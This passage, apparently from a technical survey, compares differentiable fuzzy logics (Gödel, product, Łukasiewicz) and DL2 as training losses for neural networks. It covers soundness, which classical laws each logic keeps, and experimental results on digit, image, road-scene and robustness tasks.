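We could be stricter and accept a property only if its truth degree is exactly 1. This makes product logic reliable, but not Łukasiewicz logic.

Suppose that atoms at 1 are true, atoms at 0 are false, and atoms in between may be either. The product "and", ab, is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and is 0 only if at least one input is 0. The matching "or", 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), is 1 only if at least one input is 1, and is 0 only if both are 0. Negation swaps 0 and 1. Applying these facts one connective at a time shows that a formula at 1 is true and a formula at 0 is false. The same argument works for minimum and maximum. It fails for Łukasiewicz logic, where an "or" of three atoms at 0.4 has truth degree 1 even though all three may be false.

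*Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) calls this property soundness and checks it with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Gödel and product logic are sound, but Łukasiewicz and Yager logic are not. The researchers first tried to prove Yager logic sound by analogy with the others, overlooking that it includes Łukasiewicz logic as a special case, until the proof assistant exposed the mistake.

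The atoms are comparisons between numbers. For positive numbers, "x ≤ y" has truth degree 1 if it holds and 1 − (x − y)/(x + y) if it does not, so the false statement "5 ≤ 3" gets 0.75. The statement "5 ≤ 3 or 5 ≤ 3" is also false, but Łukasiewicz logic gives it 1, product logic 0.94 and Gödel logic 0.75.

With these numbers, a cut at 0.5 would count the false atom "5 ≤ 3" as true. Minimum and maximum preserve the truth values that the cut assigns to atoms, even when those values are wrong. For comparisons defined in this way, only a truth degree of 1 means that the comparison holds.

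A false implication can also get truth degree 1. In "if 5 ≤ 3 is false, then 5 ≤ 3", the antecedent is true but has truth degree 0.25, and the consequent is false but has 0.75. The Łukasiewicz implication gives the whole statement 1, as it does whenever the antecedent's truth degree is no higher than the consequent's. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, identify this feature as the obstacle to proving Łukasiewicz logic sound. The Goguen implication shares it, so product logic with the negation 1 − x is sound only if we read "if A, then C" as "not A, or C".

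Soundness also works in only one direction, since a true statement need not reach 1. For example, Ślusarz and colleagues note that "not (5 ≤ 3)" is true but gets 0.25. They call this incompleteness and find it in all the fuzzy logics they study. Their table of definitions has another formula for "≤", which would give about 0.96, still short of 1. When the atoms are confidences from a sigmoid, they reach 1 only through rounding, so this stricter test would reject almost every property in Gödel or product logic.

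### Which classical laws survive

The table shows which classical laws hold for all truth degrees when "not A" is 1 − a.

| Law | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and A" equals A (idempotence) | yes | no | no |
| "A and (B or C)" equals "(A and B) or (A and C)" (distributivity) | yes | no | no |
| "A or not A" is fully true (excluded middle) | no | no | yes |
| "A and not A" is fully false (non-contradiction) | no | no | yes |
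| "Not not A" equals A (double negation) | yes | yes | yes |
| "Not (A and B)" equals "not A or not B" (De Morgan) | yes | yes | yes |

*Logic of Hypotheses* points to idempotence and distributivity as the respects in which Gödel logic is closest to classical logic.

No t-norm satisfies every law in the table. If a ≤ b and the t-norm is idempotent, then a = T(a, a) ≤ T(a, b) ≤ a, so T(a, b) = a. The minimum is therefore the only idempotent t-norm. Its "or" is the maximum, and max(a, 1 − a) is 1 only when a is 0 or 1, so the law of excluded middle fails.

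The table depends on the choice of negation. With the negation that Affeldt and colleagues (2026) use for Gödel and product logic, "not not A" has truth degree 1 when A has truth degree 0.2, so the double negation law fails. They also give every fuzzy logic a second "and", the minimum, alongside its t-norm. In product logic, repeating a requirement then lowers the truth degree under the t-norm but has no effect under the minimum.

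### Rewriting a property can change the verdict

Two formulas that are equivalent in classical logic can get different truth degrees in a fuzzy logic. Suppose a traffic light must be red or green but not both, and a network has confidence 0.6 in "red" and 0.3 in "green". If each confidence is converted to true or false, the network satisfies the property.

| Wording | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
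|---|---|---|---|
| (red or green) and not (red and green) | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| (red and not green) or (green and not red) | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.3 |

In product and Łukasiewicz logic, the property passes in the first wording and fails in the second.

Rewriting a formula can also change its truth degree in Gödel logic. If B has truth degree 0.9 and A has 0.6, then "(B and A) or (B and not A)" has 0.6, although it is equivalent to B in classical logic. Ties aside, the verdict stays the same, because the cut at 0.5 always matches the crisp verdict, which is the same for classically equivalent formulas.

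The order of "for all" and "and" can also matter. Ślusarz and colleagues interpret "for all" as the worst case over a region, and find that only Gödel logic always gives "for all x, A and B" the same value as "A for all x, and B for all x". Suppose the region has two points. A has truth degree 0.9 at the first and 0.6 at the second, while B has 0.6 at the first and 0.9 at the second. Product logic gives the first wording 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, the value at both points. It gives the second wording 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because it multiplies the worst value of A by the worst value of B, even though they occur at different points. Gödel logic gives both wordings 0.6.

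A formula that is always true in classical logic can act as a constraint in fuzzy logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, "not A, or A" always has truth degree 1, but "not (A or A), or A" has truth degree max(a, 1 − a), where a is the truth degree of A. This equals 1 only if a is 0 or 1. *Fuzzy Maximum Satisfiability* (2016) adds the second formula as a hard requirement for each variable, which forces all of them to 0 or 1, and can then express a classical satisfiability problem in Łukasiewicz logic.

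A tool that simplifies formulas by classical rules therefore doesn't change what a formal verifier checks, but it may change the training loss. A fair comparison between logics also requires writing the formula the same way for each.

### Tautologies as a test

Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, proposed ranking logics by how well they preserve tautologies, formulas that are true in classical logic whatever truth values their atoms take. They define the *consistency* of a tautology as its average truth degree with the atoms' values distributed uniformly from 0 to 1. For "if A, then A" with the Reichenbach implication, the truth degree is 1 − a + a², where a is the truth degree of A. Averaging over a gives a consistency of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3, or about 0.83.

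They compared Gödel logic with the Kleene-Dienes implication, product logic with either the Reichenbach or the Goguen implication, and Łukasiewicz logic. Some of the results:

| Tautology | Gödel | Product, Reichenbach | Product, Goguen | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or not A | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| If A, then (if B, then A) | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| If (A or A), then A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
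| A if and only if (A and A) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Łukasiewicz logic was the most consistent overall, and Gödel logic was the least consistent on most of the paper's tautologies. But consistency only measures whether true formulas score highly, so a logic that gave every formula truth degree 1 would be perfectly consistent. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds the truth degrees of its two inputs and caps the sum at 1, so its output can be fully true when neither input is. This raises consistency but also causes false assurance.

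A threshold of 0.5 gives a different ranking. Ties aside, a tautology never falls below 0.5 in this version of Gödel logic, because its crisp truth value is always "true", but it can in product logic. For example, if ten atoms each have truth degree 0.6, each statement "A or not A" gets 0.76, and the "and" of all ten statements gets 0.06.

Medina Grespan and colleagues also measured self-consistency, the consistency of "P if and only if P" for a given formula P. With the Goguen or Łukasiewicz implication it is always 1. With the Reichenbach implication, the result for an "and" of n atoms is

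1 − 2/2ⁿ + 3/3ⁿ − 2/4ⁿ + 1/5ⁿ

This is about 0.75 for two atoms and 0.998 for ten. They conclude that a large data set, written as one long conjunction of labels, is essentially self-consistent. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the average truth degree of such a conjunction is 1/2ⁿ, so for large n the formula mostly equates something false with itself.

The results of their experiments did not match the theoretical ranking. In one experiment, they trained a network to read handwritten digits, a second to predict the last digit of the sum of two digits, and a third to predict the last digit of their product. Only the digit reader had labels. The other two learned from rules such as "if the digits are 3 and 9, the sum ends in 2", applied to 5,000 unlabelled pairs. In another experiment, they trained a network to divide sentences into phrases, using rules about which labels can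 follow each other. The table gives the results with 1,000 labelled digits and with 10% of the labelled sentences. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

| Logic | Digits, accuracy | Sums and products, accuracy | Phrases, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 95.0% | 87.3% | 70.8 |
| Product, Reichenbach | 95.1% | 76.9% | 79.7 |
| Product, Goguen | 96.3% | 88.0% | 80.1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 95.8% | 75.9% | 76.8 |

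Medina Grespan and colleagues attribute Łukasiewicz logic's poor results to near-zero gradients at the start of training. To make it train at all, they replaced its "and" with a sum of truth degrees. Gödel logic was unstable too, so they started its training from a network already trained with the Goguen version of product logic. Two of the four rows therefore do not show what the logic achieves by itself. Where results varied widely between runs, they added three runs and averaged the best three of the six, which favours unstable methods.

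A simpler method did slightly better in most settings. It trains the digit reader first, uses the reader's predictions to label the pairs, and then trains the other two networks on those labels. With product logic, this raised accuracy on sums and products from 88.0% to 89.7%.

They recommended product logic with the Goguen implication. Later evidence on that implication is less favourable, notably the clothing experiment by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan. Gödel logic's weak results can also be explained without tautologies, since the minimum is single-passing and the labels form one long conjunction.

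### Faithful verdicts and sparse gradients

The minimum gives Gödel logic the most faithful verdicts at 0.5, but also some of the sparsest gradients.

Affeldt and colleagues (2024) compare fuzzy logics on soundness and shadow-lifting, the requirement that improving any one part of a conjunction improves the whole. Gödel logic is sound but not shadow-lifting, Łukasiewicz and Yager logic are neither, and product logic is both. Product logic looks best by these two criteria, but its soundness covers only the truth degrees 0 and 1, so its verdicts at 0.5 can still be wrong in either direction.

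The conflict is not absolute, because a t-norm other than the minimum can also preserve the verdict at 0.5. Consider

- T(a, b) = 2ab if both inputs are below 0.5,
- T(a, b) = 0.5 + 2(a − 0.5)(b − 0.5) if both are at least 0.5,
- T(a, b) = min(a, b) otherwise.

This is an ordinal sum, a standard way to build a t-norm from smaller pieces, which here are two scaled copies of the product. The result is above 0.5 exactly when both inputs are, so the earlier proof still works with the matching "or" and with 1 − x as negation. The conjunction of ten atoms at 0.9 is 0.55, which passes. At (0.9, 0.2) only the false input has a nonzero derivative, but at (0.3, 0.2) the derivatives are 0.4 and 0.6, so training raises both inputs.

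This t-norm is not idempotent, so repeating a requirement still changes the truth degree, but not the verdict. Its gradients also shrink in long conjunctions, but more slowly than with the ordinary product. In a conjunction of ten atoms, each with truth degree 0.3, each derivative is about 0.01, compared with 0.00002 for the ordinary product.

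## Do fuzzy losses improve networks on perception tasks?

Good derivatives and faithful truth values matter only if they lead to better networks. To test whether they do, researchers usually train one network on a few labelled examples, many unlabelled ones and some rules, and compare it with a network trained on the labelled examples alone.

### Handwritten digits with few labels

Van Krieken and colleagues tested this on MNIST, keeping the labels for only 1% of the images. A small network trained on those labels classified 95.2% (±0.2 points) of test images correctly. They then added a logical loss over the unlabelled images, using one of two sets of rules.

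The "same" rules concern an extra output that predicts whether two images show the same digit. If x and y are both zeros, they are the same, and if x is a zero and y is the same as x, y is a zero. The other digits have equivalent rules. Under the "sum9" rules, every image has a partner with which it adds up to nine, and any such pair must be a 0 and a 9, a 1 and an 8, and so on. The network was also trained on pairs labelled for "same" or "sum9", so the rules could transfer what it learned about pairs to single digits.

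The first experiments took all the operators from one logic and read "if A, then C" as "not A, or C".

| Logic | Accuracy with "same" rules | Accuracy with "sum9" rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Gödel | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Yager, p = 2 | 77.7% | 95.2% |
| Yager, p = 20 | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| Product, with logarithm | 96.5% | 96.1% |

Only product logic clearly improved the networks. The comparison is not quite even, because the logical loss for product logic had ten times the weight of the others. On the "sum9" rules, the Łukasiewicz logic and the Yager logic with p = 2 had zero gradient throughout training, so those networks learned nothing from the rules.

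Van Krieken and colleagues also used the hidden labels to check whether training changed truth values in the right direction. With product logic and the "same" rules, 8% of the gradient went into raising consequents, and 72% of that raised true ones. Guessing would achieve about 10%. When the Goguen implication replaced "not A, or C", 62% of the gradient went into consequents, but only 4% of that raised true ones. Accuracy fell to 94.8%, below that of the network without rules.

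### The best mixture breaks logical laws

Mixing operators gave better results. The mixture used the logarithm of the product for "for all", the generalised mean with p = 1.5 for "there exists", Yager connectives with p = 1.5, and a sigmoidal implication. Van Krieken and colleagues then replaced one operator at a time.

The choice of operator for "for all" mattered most. On the "same" rules, the mixture reached 96.3% accuracy. Replacing the logarithm of the product with the generalised mean error (p = 2) made almost no difference, but the minimum lowered accuracy to 86.6% and the Łukasiewicz version lowered it to 78.2%. On the "sum9" rules, the mixture reached 97.0%. Łukasiewicz connectives did just as well, but product connectives lowered accuracy to 20.3%. A logic built entirely from product operators had reached 96.1% on the same rules, so operators that work well in one combination can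 work very badly in another.

The mixture reached 98.0%, the best result in the paper, with both sets of rules and plain gradient descent. But the usual logical laws no longer hold for it, so equivalent statements can get different truth degrees. If A and C both have truth degree 0.5, "if A, then C" gets 0.91 and "not A, or C" gets 0.79. If a statement has truth degree 0.5 for each of two objects, "it holds for all of them" gets 0.25 and "there is no exception" gets 0.5. The loss therefore depends heavily on how the rule is written.

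The 98.0% is probably slightly too high, since Van Krieken and colleagues compared dozens of configurations by their accuracy on test images. Ladder Networks, a method that uses unlabelled images but no rules, had already done better with so few labels, reaching 98.9% with 100 labelled images. The rules also raised training time from 35 minutes to nearly two hours.

In experiments from 2026, product logic performed best of the three standard logics. It came first in the digit-addition test by Takemura and Inoue, who averaged their results over ten runs. *Time to Reason* compared the logics on learning to recognise images from rules about sequences. All three did about equally well with two classes of image, but only product logic stayed accurate as the rules grew to cover eight.

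### Objects and their parts

Researchers tried rules like the chair rule on photographs early on. Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2017), in *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation*, used 10,103 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object and 39 kinds of part. Their rules listed the possible parts of each object, for example that a part of a cat is a tail or a muzzle, and stated that nothing is part of its own part. Fast R-CNN, a leading object detector of the time, supplied a box and a set of class scores for each object. From these, the Logic Tensor Network learned to classify the object and to decide which boxes were parts of which. It used Łukasiewicz connectives and computed "for all" as a harmonic mean.

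The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. The network with rules scored 0.800 for indoor objects and Fast R-CNN scored 0.756, but Fast R-CNN was ahead by 0.05 for animals and 0.037 for vehicles. In detecting parts of indoor objects, the network scored 0.598, while a hand-written test of how far one box lies inside another scored 0.172.

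The Logic Tensor Network also used the position and size of each box, so a fairer comparison than Fast R-CNN is a Logic Tensor Network trained on the labels without the rules. The version with rules beat it on both tasks for indoor objects, and its advantage grew when Donadello and colleagues corrupted between 10% and 40% of the training labels. Still, small differences here may be due to chance, since removing half of the training data raised the score for parts from 0.598 to 0.623.

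Looking back in 2026 on a decade of such work, Rinaldi and Serafini write that rules consistently improve image interpretation compared with training on data alone. The results for animals and vehicles don't fit that claim well, and neither does the logLTN experiment in which rules about parts and wholes overwhelmed the labels.

### Road scenes

ROAD-R, the driving data set with 243 rules, is a harder test because of its size. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, first had to make the loss fit into memory. The obvious implementation stores a number for every combination of rule, label and box proposed by the detector. With 55,000 boxes per frame, ten frames, 200 rules and 50 labels, one such table takes about 20 GiB, and training needs five. Most rules contain only two labels, and the longest contains 15, so Stoian and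 colleagues went through the labels one at a time and updated only the rules that contain each label. All 243 rules then fitted on a graphics card with 24 GiB, where the obvious implementation could handle at most 40.

The logical loss was 1 minus the average truth degree over all boxes and rules. The table shows detection accuracy (mean average precision, in per cent) for different amounts of labelled data.

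| Labelled data used | No rules | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.5 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 24.5 |
| 20% | 26.8 | 30.8 | 29.1 | 27.0 |
| 50% | 31.6 | 32.7 | 34.1 | 31.7 |
| 75% | 33.6 | 34.4 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| 100% | 33.4 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 33.3 |

The rules helped most when labels were scarce, and the Gödel loss reduced performance when all the labels were used. The ranking of the logics is nearly the reverse of the one on MNIST, but it is not robust. When Stoian and colleagues trained with 10% labelled and 10% unlabelled data and switched on the logical loss only after a warm-up period, product logic came first with 27.2 and the other two logics reached about 26.8. Each figure comes from the best epoch on the validation data, with no measure of variation between runs.

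*ROAD-Waymo* (2024), a follow-up on American roads, tested the Gödel and Łukasiewicz losses. The Gödel loss gave the largest gain, which was in detecting where road users are. Stoian and colleagues reported only detection accuracy, so their results don't show whether the networks broke fewer rules.

### Computing a probability instead

A network's outputs are usually probabilities, so we can also ask how probable it is that a rule holds. The semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

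L = −log Σ p(y₁) · p(y₂) · … · p(yₙ)

The sum runs over every combination of labels y₁, …, yₙ that satisfies the rules, and each p(yᵢ) is the probability the network gives to that value of label i. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) illustrates this with the rule that at most one of two traffic lights is on. Three combinations satisfy it: only red, only green, or neither. If the network gives red a probability of 0.6 and green 0.3, the combinations have probabilities 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which sum to 0.82.

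Product logic also gives 0.82 to "not (red and green)". The two methods part ways on the rule that exactly one light is on. Its probability is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, however we write it. As in the earlier traffic-light example, product logic gives 0.59 or 0.49, depending on the wording:

- "(red or green) and not (red and green)" gets 0.72 × 0.82 = 0.59. Multiplying is correct only if the two parts are independent, and they are not, since both depend on the same two lights.
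- "(red and not green) or (green and not red)" gets 0.42 + 0.12 − 0.42 × 0.12 = 0.49. The subtraction allows for both alternatives being true at once, which is impossible here.

*LTLZinc* (2025) states that product logic matches probability when everything is independent and overestimates it otherwise. But product logic can also underestimate probability, as the second wording shows.

The semantic loss depends only on which combinations of labels the rules allow, so rewriting a rule in an equivalent form doesn't change the loss. But it treats the labels as independent. Suppose exactly one of two lights must be on, and each is equally likely to be the one. The network can only output 0.5 for each light, and the formula then gives the rule a probability of 0.5 instead of 1.

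The semantic loss can take more computation than a fuzzy loss. A fuzzy truth degree needs one pass through the formula, while the semantic loss sums over combinations of labels. For the 41 labels of ROAD-R, there could in principle be 2⁴¹ combinations, about two trillion. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) gives this combinatorial explosion as the reason fuzzy logic takes less computation. In practice, software first compiles the rules into a circuit of sums and products. The alternatives of every "or" in the circuit exclude each other and the parts of every "and" share no labels, so adding and multiplying give exact probabilities. Evaluating the circuit takes a single pass, but for some sets of rules the circuit is too large to build.

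The most extensive recent evidence concerns the semantic loss and comes from *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* by Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026). They trained networks on 18 tasks with and without this loss, five times each. They measured rule-keeping as the share of predictions that satisfy all the rules, and accuracy by the F1 score. Five of the tasks show the range of results.

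| Task | Rule-keeping, without → with | F1, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| ROAD-R | 0.65 → 0.81 | 0.27 → 0.28 |
| Sudoku | 0.11 → 0.23 | 0.74 → 0.85 |
| Sushi preferences | 0.06 → 0.88 | 0.16 → 0.18 |
| Patterns of shapes | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.87 → 0.85 |

Logical losses did not make networks follow the rules less often on any of the 18 tasks, but they changed F1 by more than 0.03 only on sudoku. A logical loss can therefore make a network much more consistent with the rules without making it noticeably more accurate. Almost a fifth of the predictions on ROAD-R still broke a rule.

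Bortolotti and colleagues also tested a stricter alternative, the semantic probabilistic layer. It gives every forbidden combination a probability of zero and rescales the rest, so no prediction can break a rule. The layer raised F1 to 0.31 on ROAD-R. On CIFAR-100, another set of photographs, it reached 0.35, compared with 0.52 for the network without rules.

All of this depends on the rules being correct. Bortolotti and colleagues had language models write some of the rules, and in one case the generated rules allowed only 2% of the combinations that the correct rules allow. Training on them reduced the share of predictions that satisfied the correct rules from 0.66 to 0.42.

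### Right sums from the wrong digits

A network can use the rules as intended and satisfy them on every training example while still assigning the wrong meanings to the concepts in them. This is called a reasoning shortcut. It differs from the shortcut satisfaction described earlier, in which a network makes a rule true by predicting that its antecedent is false.

Takemura and Inoue use a task called MNIST-Half to show that sums don't always determine the digits. A network sees pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and learns only from their sums. The pairs come in four kinds: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two kinds determine how to read 0 and 1, but there are three ways to read 2, 3 and 4 that fit the sums equally well.

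| | Images of 2 | Images of 3 | Images of 4 | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Shortcut | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Shortcut | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5, 4 + 2 = 6 |

If the network is fully confident in any of these readings, every rule is exactly true. The semantic loss and the logical losses from Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz logic are then all 0, so no choice of operators makes the loss differ between the readings.

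More rules can remove the ambiguity. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 identifies the 2s, and the rules with sums 5 and 6 then identify the 3s and 4s. Takemura and Inoue tested several methods with the original four rules, with this fifth rule added, and with 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 added as well. The methods include NeurASP and DeepProbLog, which combine neural networks with logic programs, and their own matrix method, which encodes each rule as a row of a matrix. The table gives each method's accuracy in reading single digits.

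| Method | Four rules | Five rules | Seven rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Network | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |

The Logic Tensor Network's training probably failed before it could find a shortcut, although Takemura and Inoue conclude that it and the semantic loss satisfy the rules while learning wrong concepts. MNIST's standard test set has 5,139 images of the digits 0 to 4, of which 980 are zeros and 1,135 are ones. A network that took either shortcut would read only the 0s and 1s correctly, for an accuracy of 41.2%. NeurASP and the matrix method scored almost the same with four rules, 41.1%. The Logic Tensor Network scored 19.1% in every setting, which is the accuracy of answering "0" every time, and a network that does this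 also breaks most of the rules. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is too low for any reading of the digits that satisfies 0 + 0 = 0.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that shortcuts occur, but weak evidence that fuzzy logic causes them, because the matrix method also evaluates its rules with the Łukasiewicz conjunction. Takemura and Inoue attribute the method's success to giving each combination of digits its own logical atom, which links a broken rule directly to the prediction that broke it.

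Takemura and Inoue also repeated the experiment with the hidden sixes, in which the network has to learn to recognise a 6 from a rule about upside-down nines. The network trained with the semantic loss made the antecedent false for every six and recognised none, so exact probabilities don't prevent shortcut satisfaction either. The Logic Tensor Network recognised 7.8% of the sixes and the matrix method 92.3%. Li and colleagues' method recognised none, although it had recognised 97.7% in their own experiment. Takemura and Inoue trained every method for only five epochs on 10,000 examples, which may not have been enough for some of them.

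Test data with the same combinations of concepts as the training data reveal a reasoning shortcut only if the concepts are labelled. On MNIST-Half, a network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets every sum right, even on new images, if the digits are paired in the same four ways as in training. It fails on other pairs, such as 3 and 4, for which it gives a sum of 5. Labelling some of the 2s in the training data would rule out this shortcut and the other possible one, because once the network reads 2 correctly, only the correct readings of 3 and 4 give the right sums.

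## How does DL2 handle numerical requirements and worst-case inputs?

The rules in those perception tasks are about concepts such as "cushion" or "red light", and the network's confidence in each concept can serve as a truth degree. Robustness has no such concepts, only a numerical limit that must hold for every input in a box. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) designed *DL2*, short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic, for this kind of requirement.

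### Penalties for comparisons

The atoms of DL2 are comparisons between two *terms*. A term can be any quantity with a derivative almost everywhere, such as a constant, a pixel, the network's score for one class or the total brightness of an image. DL2 gives each formula φ a penalty L(φ), which is 0 when φ holds and has no upper limit, so it can serve directly as the logical loss.

| Formula | Penalty |
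|---|---|
| s ≤ t | max(s − t, 0) |
| s ≠ t | ξ if s = t, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) |
| A or B | L(A) · L(B) |

Here ξ is a positive constant. Fischer and colleagues set it to 1 and found that its value made little difference. The other comparisons combine these two. "s = t" means "s ≤ t and t ≤ s", which has penalty |s − t|, and "s < t" means "s ≤ t and s ≠ t". The penalty for "≠" is flat except for a jump at a single point, so it never gives a useful gradient, and "<" behaves like "≤" in training.

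DL2 translates "and" into a sum of penalties, so each violated part keeps its full derivative however many parts there are. Fischer and colleagues compare this with the Łukasiewicz conjunction, using the requirement that two numbers both equal 1. If both start at 0.2, the Łukasiewicz value is 0 and its gradient is zero. The DL2 penalty is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and its derivative with respect to each number is −1, so gradient descent raises both.

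DL2 handles "or" by multiplying the penalties for the two alternatives. In one of its experiments, a network that classifies photographs should give the group "people" (baby, boy, girl, man and woman together) a probability p that is either very low or very high, for example p < 0.05 or p > 0.95. At p = 0.4 the two penalties are 0.35 and 0.55, and their product is about 0.19. The derivative is 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.2, so a gradient step lowers p towards the nearer threshold. The gradient is stronger closer to a threshold, and at p = 0.1 the derivative is 0.8. The two terms of the derivative cancel only at p = 0.5.

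### Why "not" has no formula of its own

Fuzzy logics can compute "not A" as 1 − a. DL2 has no useful way to compute the penalty for "not A" from L(A), the penalty for A, because L(A) doesn't record the margin by which a true statement holds. "2 ≤ 3" and "2 ≤ 100" both have penalty 0. Their negations, "3 < 2" and "100 < 2", should have penalties 1 and 98, but no function can map 0 to both. Slusarz and colleagues trace the missing negation to the same cause, the choice of [0, ∞] as the range of values.

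DL2 instead rewrites the formula before translating it. As in logLTN, each "not" moves inwards. In DL2, it moves until it reaches a comparison, which changes into its opposite. For example, "not (s ≤ t)" becomes "t < s", with penalty max(t − s, 0) when s and t differ. An "if A, then C" rule becomes "not A, or C", and the "not" moves into A in the same way.

### Zero exactly when the formula holds

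Fischer and colleagues' theorem is that L(φ) = 0 if and only if φ is satisfied. The proof goes through the formula from the inside out:

- max(s − t, 0) is 0 exactly when s ≤ t, and the penalty for "s ≠ t" is 0 exactly when s and t differ.
- No penalty is negative, so a sum of two penalties is 0 exactly when both are.
- A product is 0 exactly when at least one factor is.
- Rewriting "not" replaces a formula with one that is equivalent in classical logic.

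The theorem holds in both directions, whereas a true statement in a sound fuzzy logic need not reach truth degree 1. In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues used a proof assistant to check DL2's soundness for formulas without negation. They reverse the sign of DL2's values, which therefore run from −∞ to 0 in their paper.

The guarantee applies only to a penalty of exactly 0 at the input where we evaluate it, so a small nonzero penalty has no guaranteed meaning.

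### Three scores

Suppose a network gives an image the scores 2.0 for the true class and 2.3 and 1.0 for two others. These are *logits*, the raw scores that the network later converts into probabilities. The property is that the true class scores at least as high as each of the others:

y₁ ≥ y₂ and y₁ ≥ y₃

The penalty is max(2.3 − 2.0, 0) + max(1.0 − 2.0, 0) = 0.3 + 0 = 0.3. Its derivative is −1 for y₁, +1 for y₂ and 0 for y₃. If gradient descent updates the scores directly with a step size of 0.05, the first step moves y₁ to 2.05 and y₂ to 2.25, which lowers the penalty to 0.2. After two more steps, both scores are 2.15 and the penalty is 0.

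If training had stopped at 2.145 and 2.155, the penalty would have been 0.01, a thirtieth of its starting value. But the network would still have ranked the wrong class first, and a formal verifier would still have rejected it.

When both scores are 2.15, the property holds, but the gradient of the penalty is zero. The logical loss therefore does nothing to build a safety margin, and a tiny change to the image could violate the property. Cross-entropy still has a gradient here. At scores of 2.15, 2.15 and 1.0, the true class has a probability of about 0.43 and the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to y₁ is −0.57, but cross-entropy acts only on the training images.

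The simplest way to get a margin is to write it into the constraint. In their original version of the earlier rule about pictures of cars, Fischer and colleagues require the "truck" score to exceed the "dog" score by more than a constant δ.

### Searching for the worst input

"For all x in the box" covers too many inputs to add up their penalties. DL2 instead trains on the worst input that a search can find. If B(x₀) is the box of inputs within ε of the training image x₀, the objective is

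min over θ of the average of [cross-entropy at x₀ + λ · max over x in B(x₀) of L(φ)(x; θ)]

where the average runs over the training examples and λ weights the property. Training alternates between two searches. The inner one holds the parameters fixed and changes the input to break the property. The outer one holds that input fixed and takes a gradient step on the parameters to repair the damage.

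The inner search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, takes a step and moves the result back to the nearest point of the box. A pixel that starts at 0.50 with ε = 0.1 can range from 0.40 to 0.60, so if a step takes it to 0.63, the projection returns it to 0.60. After a fixed number of rounds, PGD passes the current input to the outer step.

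Without the projection, the box would have to be part of the formula, as in "if |x − x₀| ≤ ε, then the true class scores above δ". A counterexample would then have to make the sum

max(|x − x₀| − ε, 0) + max(y₁ − δ, 0)

equal to 0. Fischer and colleagues found such sums hard to minimise because the two terms can differ greatly in size. If leaving the box by 0.1 costs 0.1 but lowers the score by 2, gradient descent will leave the box. DL2 therefore removes such conditions from the formula and enforces them by projection. This works for boxes, balls and line segments, where the nearest allowed point is easy to compute.

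The inner search also has no direction to follow if it tries to increase L(φ) from an image where the property holds, because L(φ) is 0 there and usually flat around it. Fischer and colleagues instead minimise L(not φ), the penalty for failing to be a counterexample. Suppose the three scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, so that the property holds. Its negation is "y₁ < y₂ or y₁ < y₃", with penalty 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. The derivatives are 1.5 for y₁, −1.0 for y₂ and −0.5 for y₃, so the search lowers the true class's score and raises the others, especially that of the closer rival. Once y₂ overtakes y₁, the penalty is 0 and the search stops, so the violation it finds is not necessarily the worst one.

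*Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) instead maximises L(φ), which does favour worse violations but can stall where the property holds. The search starts from several random points, up to 70 in some experiments, and adapts its step size as it runs. Flinkow and colleagues did the same in 2026, and their suspicion about vanishing gradients, mentioned earlier for fuzzy logics, also covers DL2. That suspicion fits the maximising search better than the search in the original DL2 paper.

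PGD gives only a lower bound on the maximum. If it finds no violation, the property may hold, or the search may have missed one.

This treatment of "for all" is part of the training procedure, not the logic. The quantifier must stand at the front of the formula, so DL2 can't express, for example, that every input in one region is related in a given way to some input in another. Ślusarz and colleagues criticise DL2 for this and define quantifiers that can appear anywhere in a formula.

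### Asking a network for an input

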